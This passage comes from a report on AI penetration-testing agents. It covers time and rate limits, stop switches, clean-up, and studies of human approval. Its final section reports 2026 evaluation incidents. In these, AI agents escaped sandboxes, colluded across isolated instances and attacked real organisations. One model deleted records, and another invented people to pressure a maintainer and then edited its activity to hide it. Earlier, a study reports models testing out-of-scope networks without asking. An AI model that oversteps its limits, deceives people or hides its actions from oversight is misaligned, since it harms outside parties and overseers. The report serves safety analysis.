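| 10 minutes | 55% | 6.9 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 13.5 minutes | 31 minutes |
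| 90 minutes | 85% | 24.8 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 87% | 29.0 minutes | 23 minutes |

Noumi and colleagues advise choosing a longer cap when the tail parameter is uncertain, because they consider a cap that is too long less harmful than one that is too short. Their formula supports this only for tail parameters above 0.5. At 0.5, a cap three times too long is as bad as one three times too short, as the rows for 10 and 90 minutes show. Below 0.5, the cap that is too long is worse.

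The formula assumes that every finished run has the same value, even if it finds nothing, and that an unfinished run has none, although its partial output might reveal a flaw. It also assumes that each minute costs the same and that runtimes follow a Pareto distribution. Inspectra, the researchers' own system, uses a 30-minute cap for its database-query testing tool, which matches the example, but the example's numbers are illustrative. A tail parameter of 1 would double the best cap to an hour. A team would have to estimate the parameter separately for each tool.

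### Ceilings for the whole test

Inspectra limits tool time to 60 minutes per session as well as setting a deadline for each run, because per-run deadlines don't limit the number of runs. Ten 30-minute runs would still take five hours. Each run gets its own deadline or the remaining tool time, whichever is shorter, but two stuck database tests could use up the whole hour.

Inspectra's information-gathering, attack and reporting agents each have a 30-minute cap. Together they could take more than six hours if they ran one after another, but the agent in charge has a separate 180-minute limit, which keeps the whole test to three hours.

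Neither time limit controls spending on model calls. An agent that keeps repeating a one-second command uses little tool time, but each repeat adds the cost of another model call. Noumi and colleagues therefore also cap model turns, the rounds in which the model reads its input and responds. Inspectra allows 50 turns for the agent in charge, 60 for each information-gathering agent and 15 for each attacking agent. Fifteen may be too few for an unfamiliar target, because SickHackShark needed many tool calls even on easy tasks, although one turn can contain several calls.

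A target can also be set up to waste an agent's budget by offering an endless series of small steps that achieve nothing. A turn cap limits the loss but does not help the agent recognise the trap. Noumi and colleagues say that limiting how fast the agent works reduces this problem without solving it.

A spending budget depends on which models the system uses. If an expensive model costs five times as much per token as a cheap one, using the expensive model for 37.5 per cent of the tokens and the cheap one for the rest costs half as much as using the expensive model for all of them. Retrying every failed call on the expensive model can erase the saving, so Noumi and colleagues recommend recording the failure and moving on.

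Sprocket Security, which sells penetration tests, published *A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents* in August 2026. The framework treats budgets as a backup for when other controls fail. It has software end a run when money, time, the target's health or the rate of new findings reaches a limit. The limit on the rate of findings could end a useful test too soon, since the professionals in the ARTEMIS study kept finding flaws throughout.

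Commercial time limits can be much longer than Inspectra's. Escape's *Guardrails for AI App Pentesting* gives a maximum duration of 6 to 24 hours for the company's AI tester, with a default of 10 hours. The test stops when it reaches the limit.

### What a cut-off test has to report

The report should not make a page look safe if the agent had no time to check it or if nobody could judge the result. Noumi and colleagues label gaps caused by lack of time "bounded by time". They also reserve 5 to 10 per cent of the session budget for reporting, so that an agent that runs out of time can still explain what it missed. In a three-hour session, that is 9 to 18 minutes.

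With the 30-minute cap in the example, about a quarter of the runs would end unfinished and get these labels. The gaps in testing would be concentrated on slow pages, because those would reach their deadlines most often.

OWASP requires companies to disclose which kinds of weakness a test covered, even at the lowest tier of its standard. Sprocket Security's framework also requires the report to explain why the agent left anything out. The shop's owner could then decide whether to pay for another evening of testing or accept the risk.

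### Requests per second and account lockouts

A rate limit keeps an agent from overwhelming a target with traffic. It matters most on live systems, where the agent competes with customers for the same server. Vendors and OWASP suggest quite different rates:

- Escape's *Rate Limiting Configuration* covers the company's ordinary scanner.
- Pensar's *Rate Limiting* describes a limit that customers can switch off.
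- OWASP's *Safety Controls*, a guide to implementing the standard, suggests lower rates for actions that could do more harm. The guide is advice and is not binding.

| Product or guide | Range, in requests per second | Default or suggested start |
|---|---|---|
| Escape, AI tester | 10–100 | 20 |
| Escape, ordinary scanner | 1–1,000 | 100, or 500 for profiles created in its web interface |
| Pensar | 1–200, or no limit | Depends on the environment |
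| OWASP | Depends on the target's capacity | 100 for low-impact actions, 10 for critical ones |

Escape calls its default limit of 20 requests per second conservative and advises customers to raise it only if the target can handle more, but the default still allows up to 720,000 requests in a ten-hour test. The number of requests is also a crude measure of load, because one search of a shop's whole catalogue can burden the server more than many requests for a simple page. Some traffic may not be limited at all. For example, the limit on Escape's ordinary scanner does not slow down its browser navigation.

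OWASP's suggested defaults would not suit every client either. The guide recommends capping a test's total traffic at 5 gigabits per second, which could be several times the capacity of a small company's internet connection. It does tell companies to adjust all the values to the target.

Software can also adjust the rate during a test. According to XBOW's *Troubleshooting assessments*, its system monitors errors and timeouts and slows its attacks when a site has trouble responding. If the site does not improve, the system stops all attacks and runs only health checks until the site recovers. This method responds to the actual load on the server, but customers may notice a slowdown before the software detects it.

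Rate limits do not prevent account lockouts. Many organisations lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so an agent can lock out staff with very little traffic. The security company Sophos asks clients before a test how many failures lock an account, over what period the system counts them, and how long a lockout lasts. Some accounts may have stricter rules.

Horizon3's *Attack Configuration*, a reference page for the company's NodeZero testing product, lists a default of two password attempts per user every 60 minutes. NodeZero stops trying passwords on a domain when it detects three or more locked-out users. In the twelve-person garden shop, a quarter of the staff could lose access before the test stopped. Horizon3 rates the option a moderate risk and recommends leaving room for users' own mistakes.

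### Bans on destructive actions

Speed and time limits cannot prevent harm from a single bad action, such as deleting an online shop's orders, so some products restrict what a test may do. CodeWall's *Set Execution Options* offers a Safe mode, which only gathers and analyses information, and a Full mode, which also exploits weaknesses to confirm them. Safe mode does not provide the confirmation that distinguishes a penetration test from a scan.

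A less drastic rule is to stop at the least harmful proof. Under Sprocket Security's framework, an agent that could read a whole customer table should retrieve only enough to show it has access. If it has to change something, it should change only test data it created.

Software cannot always tell in advance which actions are destructive. A badly designed online shop might delete an order whenever somebody opens a certain link, and the request would look like an ordinary page visit. Horizon3 says in *Safety and Impact* that a model assesses the risk of each action in NodeZero's web tests and ordinary code enforces the result. The limit therefore depends on the model recognising the risk. NodeZero lists the pages it skipped so that customers can decide whether to include them next time.

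Exploits can also crash a machine by accident. *Attack Configuration* rates two exploits as high risk for this reason and advises against using one of them on production systems. A check for unprotected printers has a moderate risk rating because it makes some printer models print pages.

The ratings cover only disruption during the test. One option rated "none" can leave behind an administrator account that somebody may have to remove by hand. Another can leave a user with extra privileges if clean-up fails. Customers who rely on the ratings alone could therefore enable an option that makes their systems less secure after the test.

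Picus, another security company, launched a product in November 2026 for testing live systems. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Picus launches autonomous penetration testing with controls* that customers approve the scope and techniques beforehand, and that hard-deny rules block destructive actions whatever the agent finds. Customers choose a Cautious, Standard or Elevated operating level. They can use an agent that selects its own techniques, still in early access, or a more predictable library of pre-tested techniques. The product also logs every action and has a stop switch.

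These descriptions come from Picus, and Lagonsin cites no independent test of the controls. Picus says that even its most limited level can reveal a complete attack path. The announcement does not specify which actions each level permits, so a customer would need to find out what "Cautious" allows before using it on a live shop.

### Stopping a test

A stop switch limits the damage when other controls fail or somebody notices a problem the software missed. OWASP's guide recommends stopping in two stages. The system first stops launching new actions within five seconds, but lets requests already under way finish. Within 60 seconds, it closes all connections and frees its resources. At Escape's default rate, an agent could send another 100 requests in those first five seconds.

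Stopping the test must not depend on other tasks, such as writing a log entry or notifying the client, so that it still works if the logging system fails. The guide recommends trying the switch before each test, and Sprocket Security's framework requires it. This check should cover programs that the agent has already started on the target, because closing a connection may not end them.

Escape lets customers cancel one test or use an organisation-wide switch that cancels every test, blocks new ones and skips scheduled ones. The switch is useful when a problem could affect several tests, for example after a faulty update. NodeZero lets users pause or end a web test, and XBOW's *Monitor assessment* describes a live request-rate display next to pause and cancel buttons.

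A person may not react fast enough, so OWASP also requires tests to stop automatically when the target's health deteriorates. Its guide suggests checking production systems every minute. One failed check, or a response time more than twice the norm, triggers an escalation. Five failed checks in a row end the test. By then the shop could have been down for about five minutes, so the guide also recommends network equipment that suspends traffic to a struggling machine sooner.

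Many small actions can add up to a serious disruption even if each one is acceptable. The guide suggests giving each action a risk score that fades over time and stopping the test when the total gets too high:

current risk = original risk × e^(−0.1 × hours since the action)

With this formula, an action's score halves in about seven hours, but in another example from the same guide it halves after five minutes. An agent that could continue under one setting might have to stop under the other, and the guide gives no measurements to show which works better.

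### Cleaning up and restoring the target

Stopping a test does not undo its changes, and may prevent the agent from cleaning up, for example by deleting a test account. OWASP's guide recommends recording the system's state before and after every reversible change, and testing the restoration procedure on a copy. Some actions, such as deleting data that has no backup, are permanent.

After the test, software compares files, settings and user accounts with a record made beforehand. In the garden shop, this might show that the agent removed its test orders but left a customer account open. The owner could also restore the duplicate site from a backup, which would be much harder on a live shop that had taken real orders in the meantime.

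Horizon3 acknowledges that "production-safe does not mean that testing makes no changes". NodeZero's web tests may create accounts, publish posts or leave test data. The product logs these items so customers can remove any that its automatic clean-up misses. *Attack Configuration* warns that clean-up can fail for more than a dozen options, usually in exceptional cases. Horizon3 does not give a failure rate.

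OWASP's standard treats stopping as more urgent than restoring:

| Control | Lowest tier | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stop switch | 1 | MUST |
| Rate limits | 1 | MUST |
| Automatic stop when the target's health deteriorates | 1 | MUST |
| Check of the target's condition after the test | 1 | MUST |
| Tracking and reversal of changes | 2 | MUST |
| Automated clean-up | 2 | MUST |
| Automatic end after a maximum duration | 3 | SHOULD |

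A Tier 1 system therefore has to check for damage but need not be able to repair it. Even Tier 1 systems must keep to the agreed testing hours, so the standard is stricter about time than the last row suggests. A system could still run unattended for a very long time if the agreement allowed it.

### How often tests cause disruption

There is little public evidence about how often authorised tests damage systems within their scope. Java Backend Technology's *What Caused the Massive P1 Outage?* describes one case, which involved an ordinary security scanner, not a language model. The scanner checked for weak passwords by repeatedly trying to log in, which triggered a bug that reset every user's password. The account is anonymous and outsiders cannot verify it. If it is accurate, the scanner also exposed a weakness, since an attacker might have triggered the same bug.

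Other sources warn of harm but don't describe actual cases. Rapid7's *Being Fearless in Pentesting* says that scanning the wrong machine in a sensitive environment could cause an outage costing millions of dollars, or injure or kill someone. Amazon Web Services warns that using its AI tester on production systems may delete data or disrupt services, and advises customers to test an isolated copy without real customer data. Lovable, an AI app-building service, makes users acknowledge a warning about database changes before they start an AI test by the security company Aikido.

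There seems to be no well-documented public case of a language model causing an outage, mass lockouts or data loss while running a test within its agreed scope. This is only weak evidence of safety, because clients and testing companies have little reason to publicise such accidents. The ARTEMIS study had none, but it covered only a few supervised runs.

There is equally little evidence that the limits work. Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of these vendors' rate limits, stop switches or clean-up procedures, and Sprocket Security acknowledges that nobody has independently validated its framework across several vendors. Buyers can read claims that a product stops within seconds or removes its test accounts, but they have no public figures for how often it fails.

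## Human approval and supervision

A stop switch limits damage only if somebody notices the problem in time. Most testers who use a model stay involved while it works, choosing targets, approving risky steps and checking results. How much they can control depends on how they divide the work with the model.

### Four ways to share a test

*Beyond Automation*, from November 2026, combines a survey of testers, an experiment, and an analysis of what people told the model during the experiment. The survey distinguishes four ways of dividing a test:

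| Arrangement | What it could look like in the web shop | People who mainly work this way | Share who named leaving the scope as a main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local help | The tester runs the test and asks the model what an error message means | 18 | 6% |
| Delegated subtask | The tester has the model list the shop's pages, then decides what to do next | 27 | 26% |
| Joint decisions | The tester and the model discuss which page to attack and revise the plan together | 54 | 17% |
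| Delegated goal | The tester gives the model the scope and a goal, then watches and steps in when necessary | 60 | 43% |

The 167 respondents had a median of three years' testing experience, and 95.2 per cent had used a model in a test during the past year. The largest group of these users mainly delegated a whole goal to the model. The roles were reversed in 2023, when PentestGPT chose the steps and a person carried them out. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes this as a change from AI-guided humans to human-guided AI.

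People who used a model only for local help complained most often that it misread the target (56 per cent). Those who delegated subtasks complained most often that it lost track of logins, network routes and other changing conditions (59 per cent). Only those who delegated a whole goal complained most often that it went outside the scope of the test. Each person could name at most two problems and had chosen how much to delegate, so these figures do not prove that delegation causes models to exceed the scope.

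Of the 60 people who delegated a goal to the model, 46 still had to intervene. Among all users, 86.8 per cent intervened, mostly at key decisions, and 74.8 per cent checked the model's output thoroughly before building on it. Asked to imagine a system with the technical ability to complete a whole test by itself, 85.0 per cent of respondents still wanted people to stay involved, most often to control risk and keep the test within its limits.

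The respondents were volunteers from security communities, and about 96 per cent answered from internet addresses in mainland China. People with no interest in language models may have ignored the survey, so 95.2 per cent is probably too high for testers in general. Testers also benefit from saying that testers are necessary. But companies that sell automation depend on people too. *Cybersecurity AI* points out that XBOW described its system as requiring no human input, although a human team was closely involved.

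### Where agents ask for approval

An approval gate holds an action until a person accepts or refuses it. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. In a penetration test, that could mean a request at almost every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode, in which an automatic check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky.

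Other products involve a person only at certain points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return an action to a person, who can change its details as well as accept or refuse it. For penetration tests, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends requiring approval for ambiguous or high-risk actions, while OWASP bases approval on its levels of autonomy.

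In the web shop, the agent might have to get human approval before its first attack, before any request that could change an order, and whenever it finds a machine whose owner is unclear.

A person can also approve a whole plan at once, which reduces interruptions. But a test plan changes with almost every result, so the approved plan may soon bear little resemblance to what the agent is doing. Alternatively, the agent can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests for approval by 84 per cent. A testing agent's sandbox would also need to filter outgoing traffic, because the agent has to reach its target over a network.

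### Why people approve without looking

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that asks its reviewer about five actions a day and one that asks about five hundred. After hundreds of harmless requests, the second system's reviewer is likely to approve a harmful one out of habit, even though that system looks stricter.

Anthropic found that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

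The automatic check in auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. But a person who saw only the doubtful cases might have paid more attention. Anthropic was also promoting the automatic check, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. The check looks for destructive actions and actions aimed outside the user's own environment. Much of a legitimate penetration test consists of such actions, so the 89 per cent figure probably does not apply to penetration testing.

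People working on security tasks also approve quickly. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, who used a chat assistant during a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest. Most had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a model's commands before running them, but participants rejected fewer than 1 per cent of its commands during the contest. When they followed the model's suggestions for next steps, they took a median of 14 seconds to do so. Participants ran the commands themselves, which looks like close supervision, but an expert who reviewed some of the logs thought they were mostly passing text between the model and the computer.

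Some approval requests give the reviewer too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that requests typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a script may look routine whatever the script contains. Attackers can exploit this weakness. The Singapore document cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary.

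In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61 per cent) than among the rest (67 per cent). Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to look less closely at requests. Those who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after a change tended to approve several risky types of action more carefully. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to check, although a survey cannot show that it makes them more careful.

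People also approve unnecessary actions even when they have had little time to tire. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of those seven. Some of the seven looked helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

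Another group of participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" 81 per cent of the time and later approved 67 per cent of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Professional testers should understand scope better, but an extra server can look just as useful to them as the phone call did to the participants. In the web shop, the payment firm belongs under "never", because "ask" would leave the decision to a tester in the middle of a promising attack.

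### Forty testers on the same network

*Beyond Automation* measured what happens when people supervise a model during an open-ended test. The researchers recruited 40 people and paired them by testing experience. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model.

Each participant had eight hours on a separate copy of the same network. They received one starting address and the scope, and had to discover the rest. The network had a public-facing part and three internal networks that they could reach only by breaking in. The researchers checked each reported finding against the evidence and awarded it one to eight points for severity. They also ran the same model once without a person.

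| | With a model | Without a model | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Mean number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding on an internal machine | 13 (65%) | 3 (15%) | 0 |
| Runs with out-of-scope actions | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Out-of-scope actions in total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model both scored higher and had more findings. Serious flaws accounted for 78 per cent of the difference in mean score. Using the model cost only about 5 per cent of each participant's payment of 1,000 yuan (around $150).

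The highest score came from someone without a model, and people without a model made 16 findings that nobody with one made, 11 of them high or critical. People with the model tended to follow similar routes. Of the 13 who reached the internal networks, 12 got in through the same application. Two people without a model got in through a network gateway, which nobody with the model managed to do. Clients who hire several testing companies for a broader view may therefore gain less if the companies all use the same model.

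The model group also gave reviewers about three times as many possible findings to check, 411 against the other group's 139. The error rates were fairly similar, with reviewers rejecting 25.5 per cent of the model group's findings and about 19 per cent of the other group's.

The unsupervised agent scored above the average for people working with the model, but it spent its time on one public-facing application and never reached an internal machine. This is only weak evidence that it needed a person to get further, because even with the supervised agents' 65 per cent chance of reaching an internal machine, it would fail to do so in about a third of runs.

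But in Tang and colleagues' contest, the best unsupervised agent would have placed second among the human teams, and vague instructions often held back the people who used a model. A person may contribute more in an open-ended test, where somebody has to choose what to attack.

### How supervised tests left the scope

Fifteen of the 20 people with a model had at least one out-of-scope action, compared with two of the 20 without one. If the model made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand experiments.

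The number of actions varied much more from person to person. Four people had between 85 and 133 each, which made up 87 per cent of the group's total, while the other 11 had between 1 and 11. With those four and their partners left out, 11 of 16 people with a model still left the scope, compared with 2 of 16 without one. The total of 505 is therefore a poor guide to a typical run, but the finding that most supervised runs left the scope does not depend on a few extreme cases.

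The researchers counted both successful and failed attempts. They counted a scan of a whole forbidden network as one action, the same as a single operation against one forbidden machine. The totals therefore do not measure how many outside systems the testers contacted or how much harm they could have done.

Testers with a model took 63 times as many out-of-scope actions as testers without one. They also did more work, but this probably does not explain the whole difference, since they had only 2.7 times as many valid findings. Getting further into the network does not fully explain it either, because the agent working alone went out of scope 73 times without reaching an internal machine.

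In one run, the tester asked the model to check its connection to two permitted networks. The model found a third network, which was outside the scope, and tested it without asking. In another run, the model refused to test networks outside the scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the run.

In a third case, the approval process caused a problem. The model offered the tester several next steps, including testing an excluded network, and the tester chose the excluded network. The model treated the choice as permission. It later identified the network as outside the original scope, but continued because the tester had approved it. Software that keeps the scope fixed would prevent a tester's approval from adding a target.

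A tester can stop an out-of-scope action by refusing it in time. One tester explicitly prohibited some out-of-scope targets the model had identified, and the model did not carry out the actions it had proposed against them.

### What the testers told the model

The researchers found 1,131 interventions in the logs and screen recordings of the 20 people who used the model. They classified each one by its purpose and by whether the person stepped in unprompted or the model had paused for a reply.

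| What the person did | All 1,131 interventions | 517 unprompted | 614 when the model was waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered the model towards a target, method or next step | 48.1% | 42.0% | 53.3% |
| Restricted or stopped its work | 21.5% | 39.1% | 6.7% |
| Approved its proposal or let it continue | 17.1% | 5.6% | 26.7% |

An intervention could have more than one purpose, and the table omits three others: giving information, asking for a check and correcting an error.

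About 200 of the 243 restrictions came from people who stepped in unprompted. A system that relied on the model to prompt people at the right moments might have missed most of these restrictions. Experienced Claude Code users seem to supervise in a similar way. In a study described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they approved more actions automatically than other users but also interrupted more often.

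To interrupt an agent, a supervisor needs to see what it is doing and have a reliable way to stop it. Lin and colleagues had three independent ways to stop the agent in their test on a university network: ending its process, shutting down its machine, or cutting its network connection.

The model switched to another line of attack or added one in 44.5 per cent of cases after people steered or restricted it, compared with 16.1 per cent after other interventions. When it did neither after being steered or restricted, it may still have followed the instruction, because a tester can tell a model to work differently on the same target.

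Some of these decisions changed the outcome of a test. When the model reported to one tester that it had no ways left to get in, the tester asked for a broader search, and the model then reached the internal networks. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped. A third moved the model away from the application that the unsupervised agent had been stuck on, and the model got further through another application. The model also found a mistake in one person's reading of the network's routes.

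Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.70). But testers also have more to decide when a test is going well, so success may partly explain the extra interventions. One tester intervened 83 times and scored 135, while another used about as many tokens, intervened 14 times and scored 12. A third scored 126 with only 27 interventions, but used roughly three times as many tokens.

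The median tester intervened 44 times in eight hours, or about once every 11 minutes. At that rate, someone supervising five agents would have to step in about every two minutes. While the supervisor dealt with one agent, others might be waiting for an answer or testing outside the agreed scope. This limits how much a testing company can save by assigning more agents to each supervisor.

### Whether supervision can keep a test in scope

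One reading of the experiment is that supervision does not keep tests in scope. The testers knew the limits, had at most eight hours of work to follow and could stop the model at any time, yet three-quarters of their runs left the scope. The studies of approval requests make this result less surprising, and adding more requests could make people less attentive.

The other explanation is that the testers could not do the job with the tools they had. A single instruction could set off a long series of commands against several machines, too many for a person to check one by one. The researchers favour this explanation and recommend software that checks each action's target and restricts network access. Supervision may also have helped somewhat, since 16 of the 20 supervised runs had fewer out-of-scope actions than the agent alone, but this is uncertain because there was only one unsupervised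 run.

The experiment used one network and one model, and the researchers chose the model partly because it seldom interrupted authorised security work. Another model might stay within the scope more often, and another network might have fewer forbidden targets. The participants responded to a public call and worked in an isolated environment where overreach could not hurt a real company, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a client. But the people without a model worked under the same conditions and rarely left the scope. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that using the model increased overreach than of how large the increase was.

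Both readings support enforcing the scope in software. The researchers counted only actions against machines and networks outside the scope, and a mediator can block actions of this kind. None of the groups worked with a mediator, so the experiment does not show how many of the 505 actions one would have stopped.

The study did not count forbidden actions against permitted machines. Some of these actions need a person's judgement, but people disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who rated 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about which were risky (0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The client and the testing company would need to settle such cases in the rules of engagement before the test.

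Better requests might help with the decisions that remain. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, although plans may also contain more to object to. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that requests show whether an action is reversible, and that users be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, if the tester refuses one request to the shop's payment firm, the agent should not look for another way to reach the firm.

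## Security tests that reached systems outside the test

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models in their security tests had acted against real people and organisations. The tests were laboratory evaluations of how well a model can attack computers. No customer had ordered them, and the intended targets were practice systems.

| Tester | Who was affected | When it happened | Who noticed |
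|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, and some accounts on other services | Mainly 8–13 July | Hugging Face first; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, and others in an incident it found later | From January | Anthropic, when it reviewed old records in July and August |
| AISI | An open-source project and people connected with it | 25–28 July | AISI's security team on 28 July |

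### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal package service. OpenAI describes its prompts for such tests as lightweight and generic.

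The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI reports that they then ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took login details and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, joined the attack on Hugging Face. The counts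 are approximate because the researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records.

OpenAI first described the agents' attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that it was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them properly. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

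OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent leaving messages, as well as some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity knocked out the package service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its security evaluations three days later. Hugging Face detected the later intrusion itself and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

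OpenAI has since restricted access to the main model involved, an internal prototype, and is building more isolated test environments. It also announced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that software will monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

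### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into real systems in six of them. All six were capture-the-flag tasks in environments run by Irregular, the company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. The prompts did not specify which systems the model could attack. They described a simulation without internet access, but the machines had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

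- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Over four runs, it took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that it had deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
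- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other incident as severe.

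The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions and might never have found out about them without the review.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and later resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists its current requirements for outside testers. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. Testers must also confirm that each task has a solution, state the permitted targets and actions, and use a live monitor that can end the run.

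Anthropic tells testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the claim false.

### AISI's practice networks

AISI was using seven models to compare a new practice network with an older one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet for other purposes.

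In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm but warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

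The activity went undetected for three days because nothing was monitoring the evaluation as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring then picked it up, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI now requires a reason for giving an evaluation internet access. It is also adding live monitoring and checks to confirm that each task can be solved in the intended way.

### Faulty tests, unclear instructions or misbehaving models

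In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models claimed to believe. The cases from all three testers involve some mixture of a faulty set-up, unclear instructions and a model that went past a limit it could have recognised.

The case for blaming a faulty set-up is strongest at Anthropic, where the models did not have to break out of anything. The company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. At AISI, some prompts wrongly implied that the agent could not finish the task without exceeding its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

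OpenAI meant its environment to be isolated, but the agents broke out of it. The main fault in the test itself was that many tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. This helps explain why the agents looked for another way to succeed, but not why they were willing to attack another company.

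Unclear instructions probably mattered most with Opus 4.7. In its written reasoning, the model identified the target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A rule against contacting outsiders might have helped in AISI's tests, but the institute did not try one.

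In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the prompt and harness used in its commercial products. The experiment changed both at once, so it does not show how much the prompt's wording contributed.

The clearest evidence that models crossed a limit they could recognise comes from OpenAI. One agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another noted that its task did not cover Hugging Face and paused, but went ahead when a different agent told it to. Some agents read the same messages and refused to take part, so the limit was clear enough for at least some of them to act on, even though their prompts were generic.

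Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's tests is harder to interpret. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only about 1 per cent.

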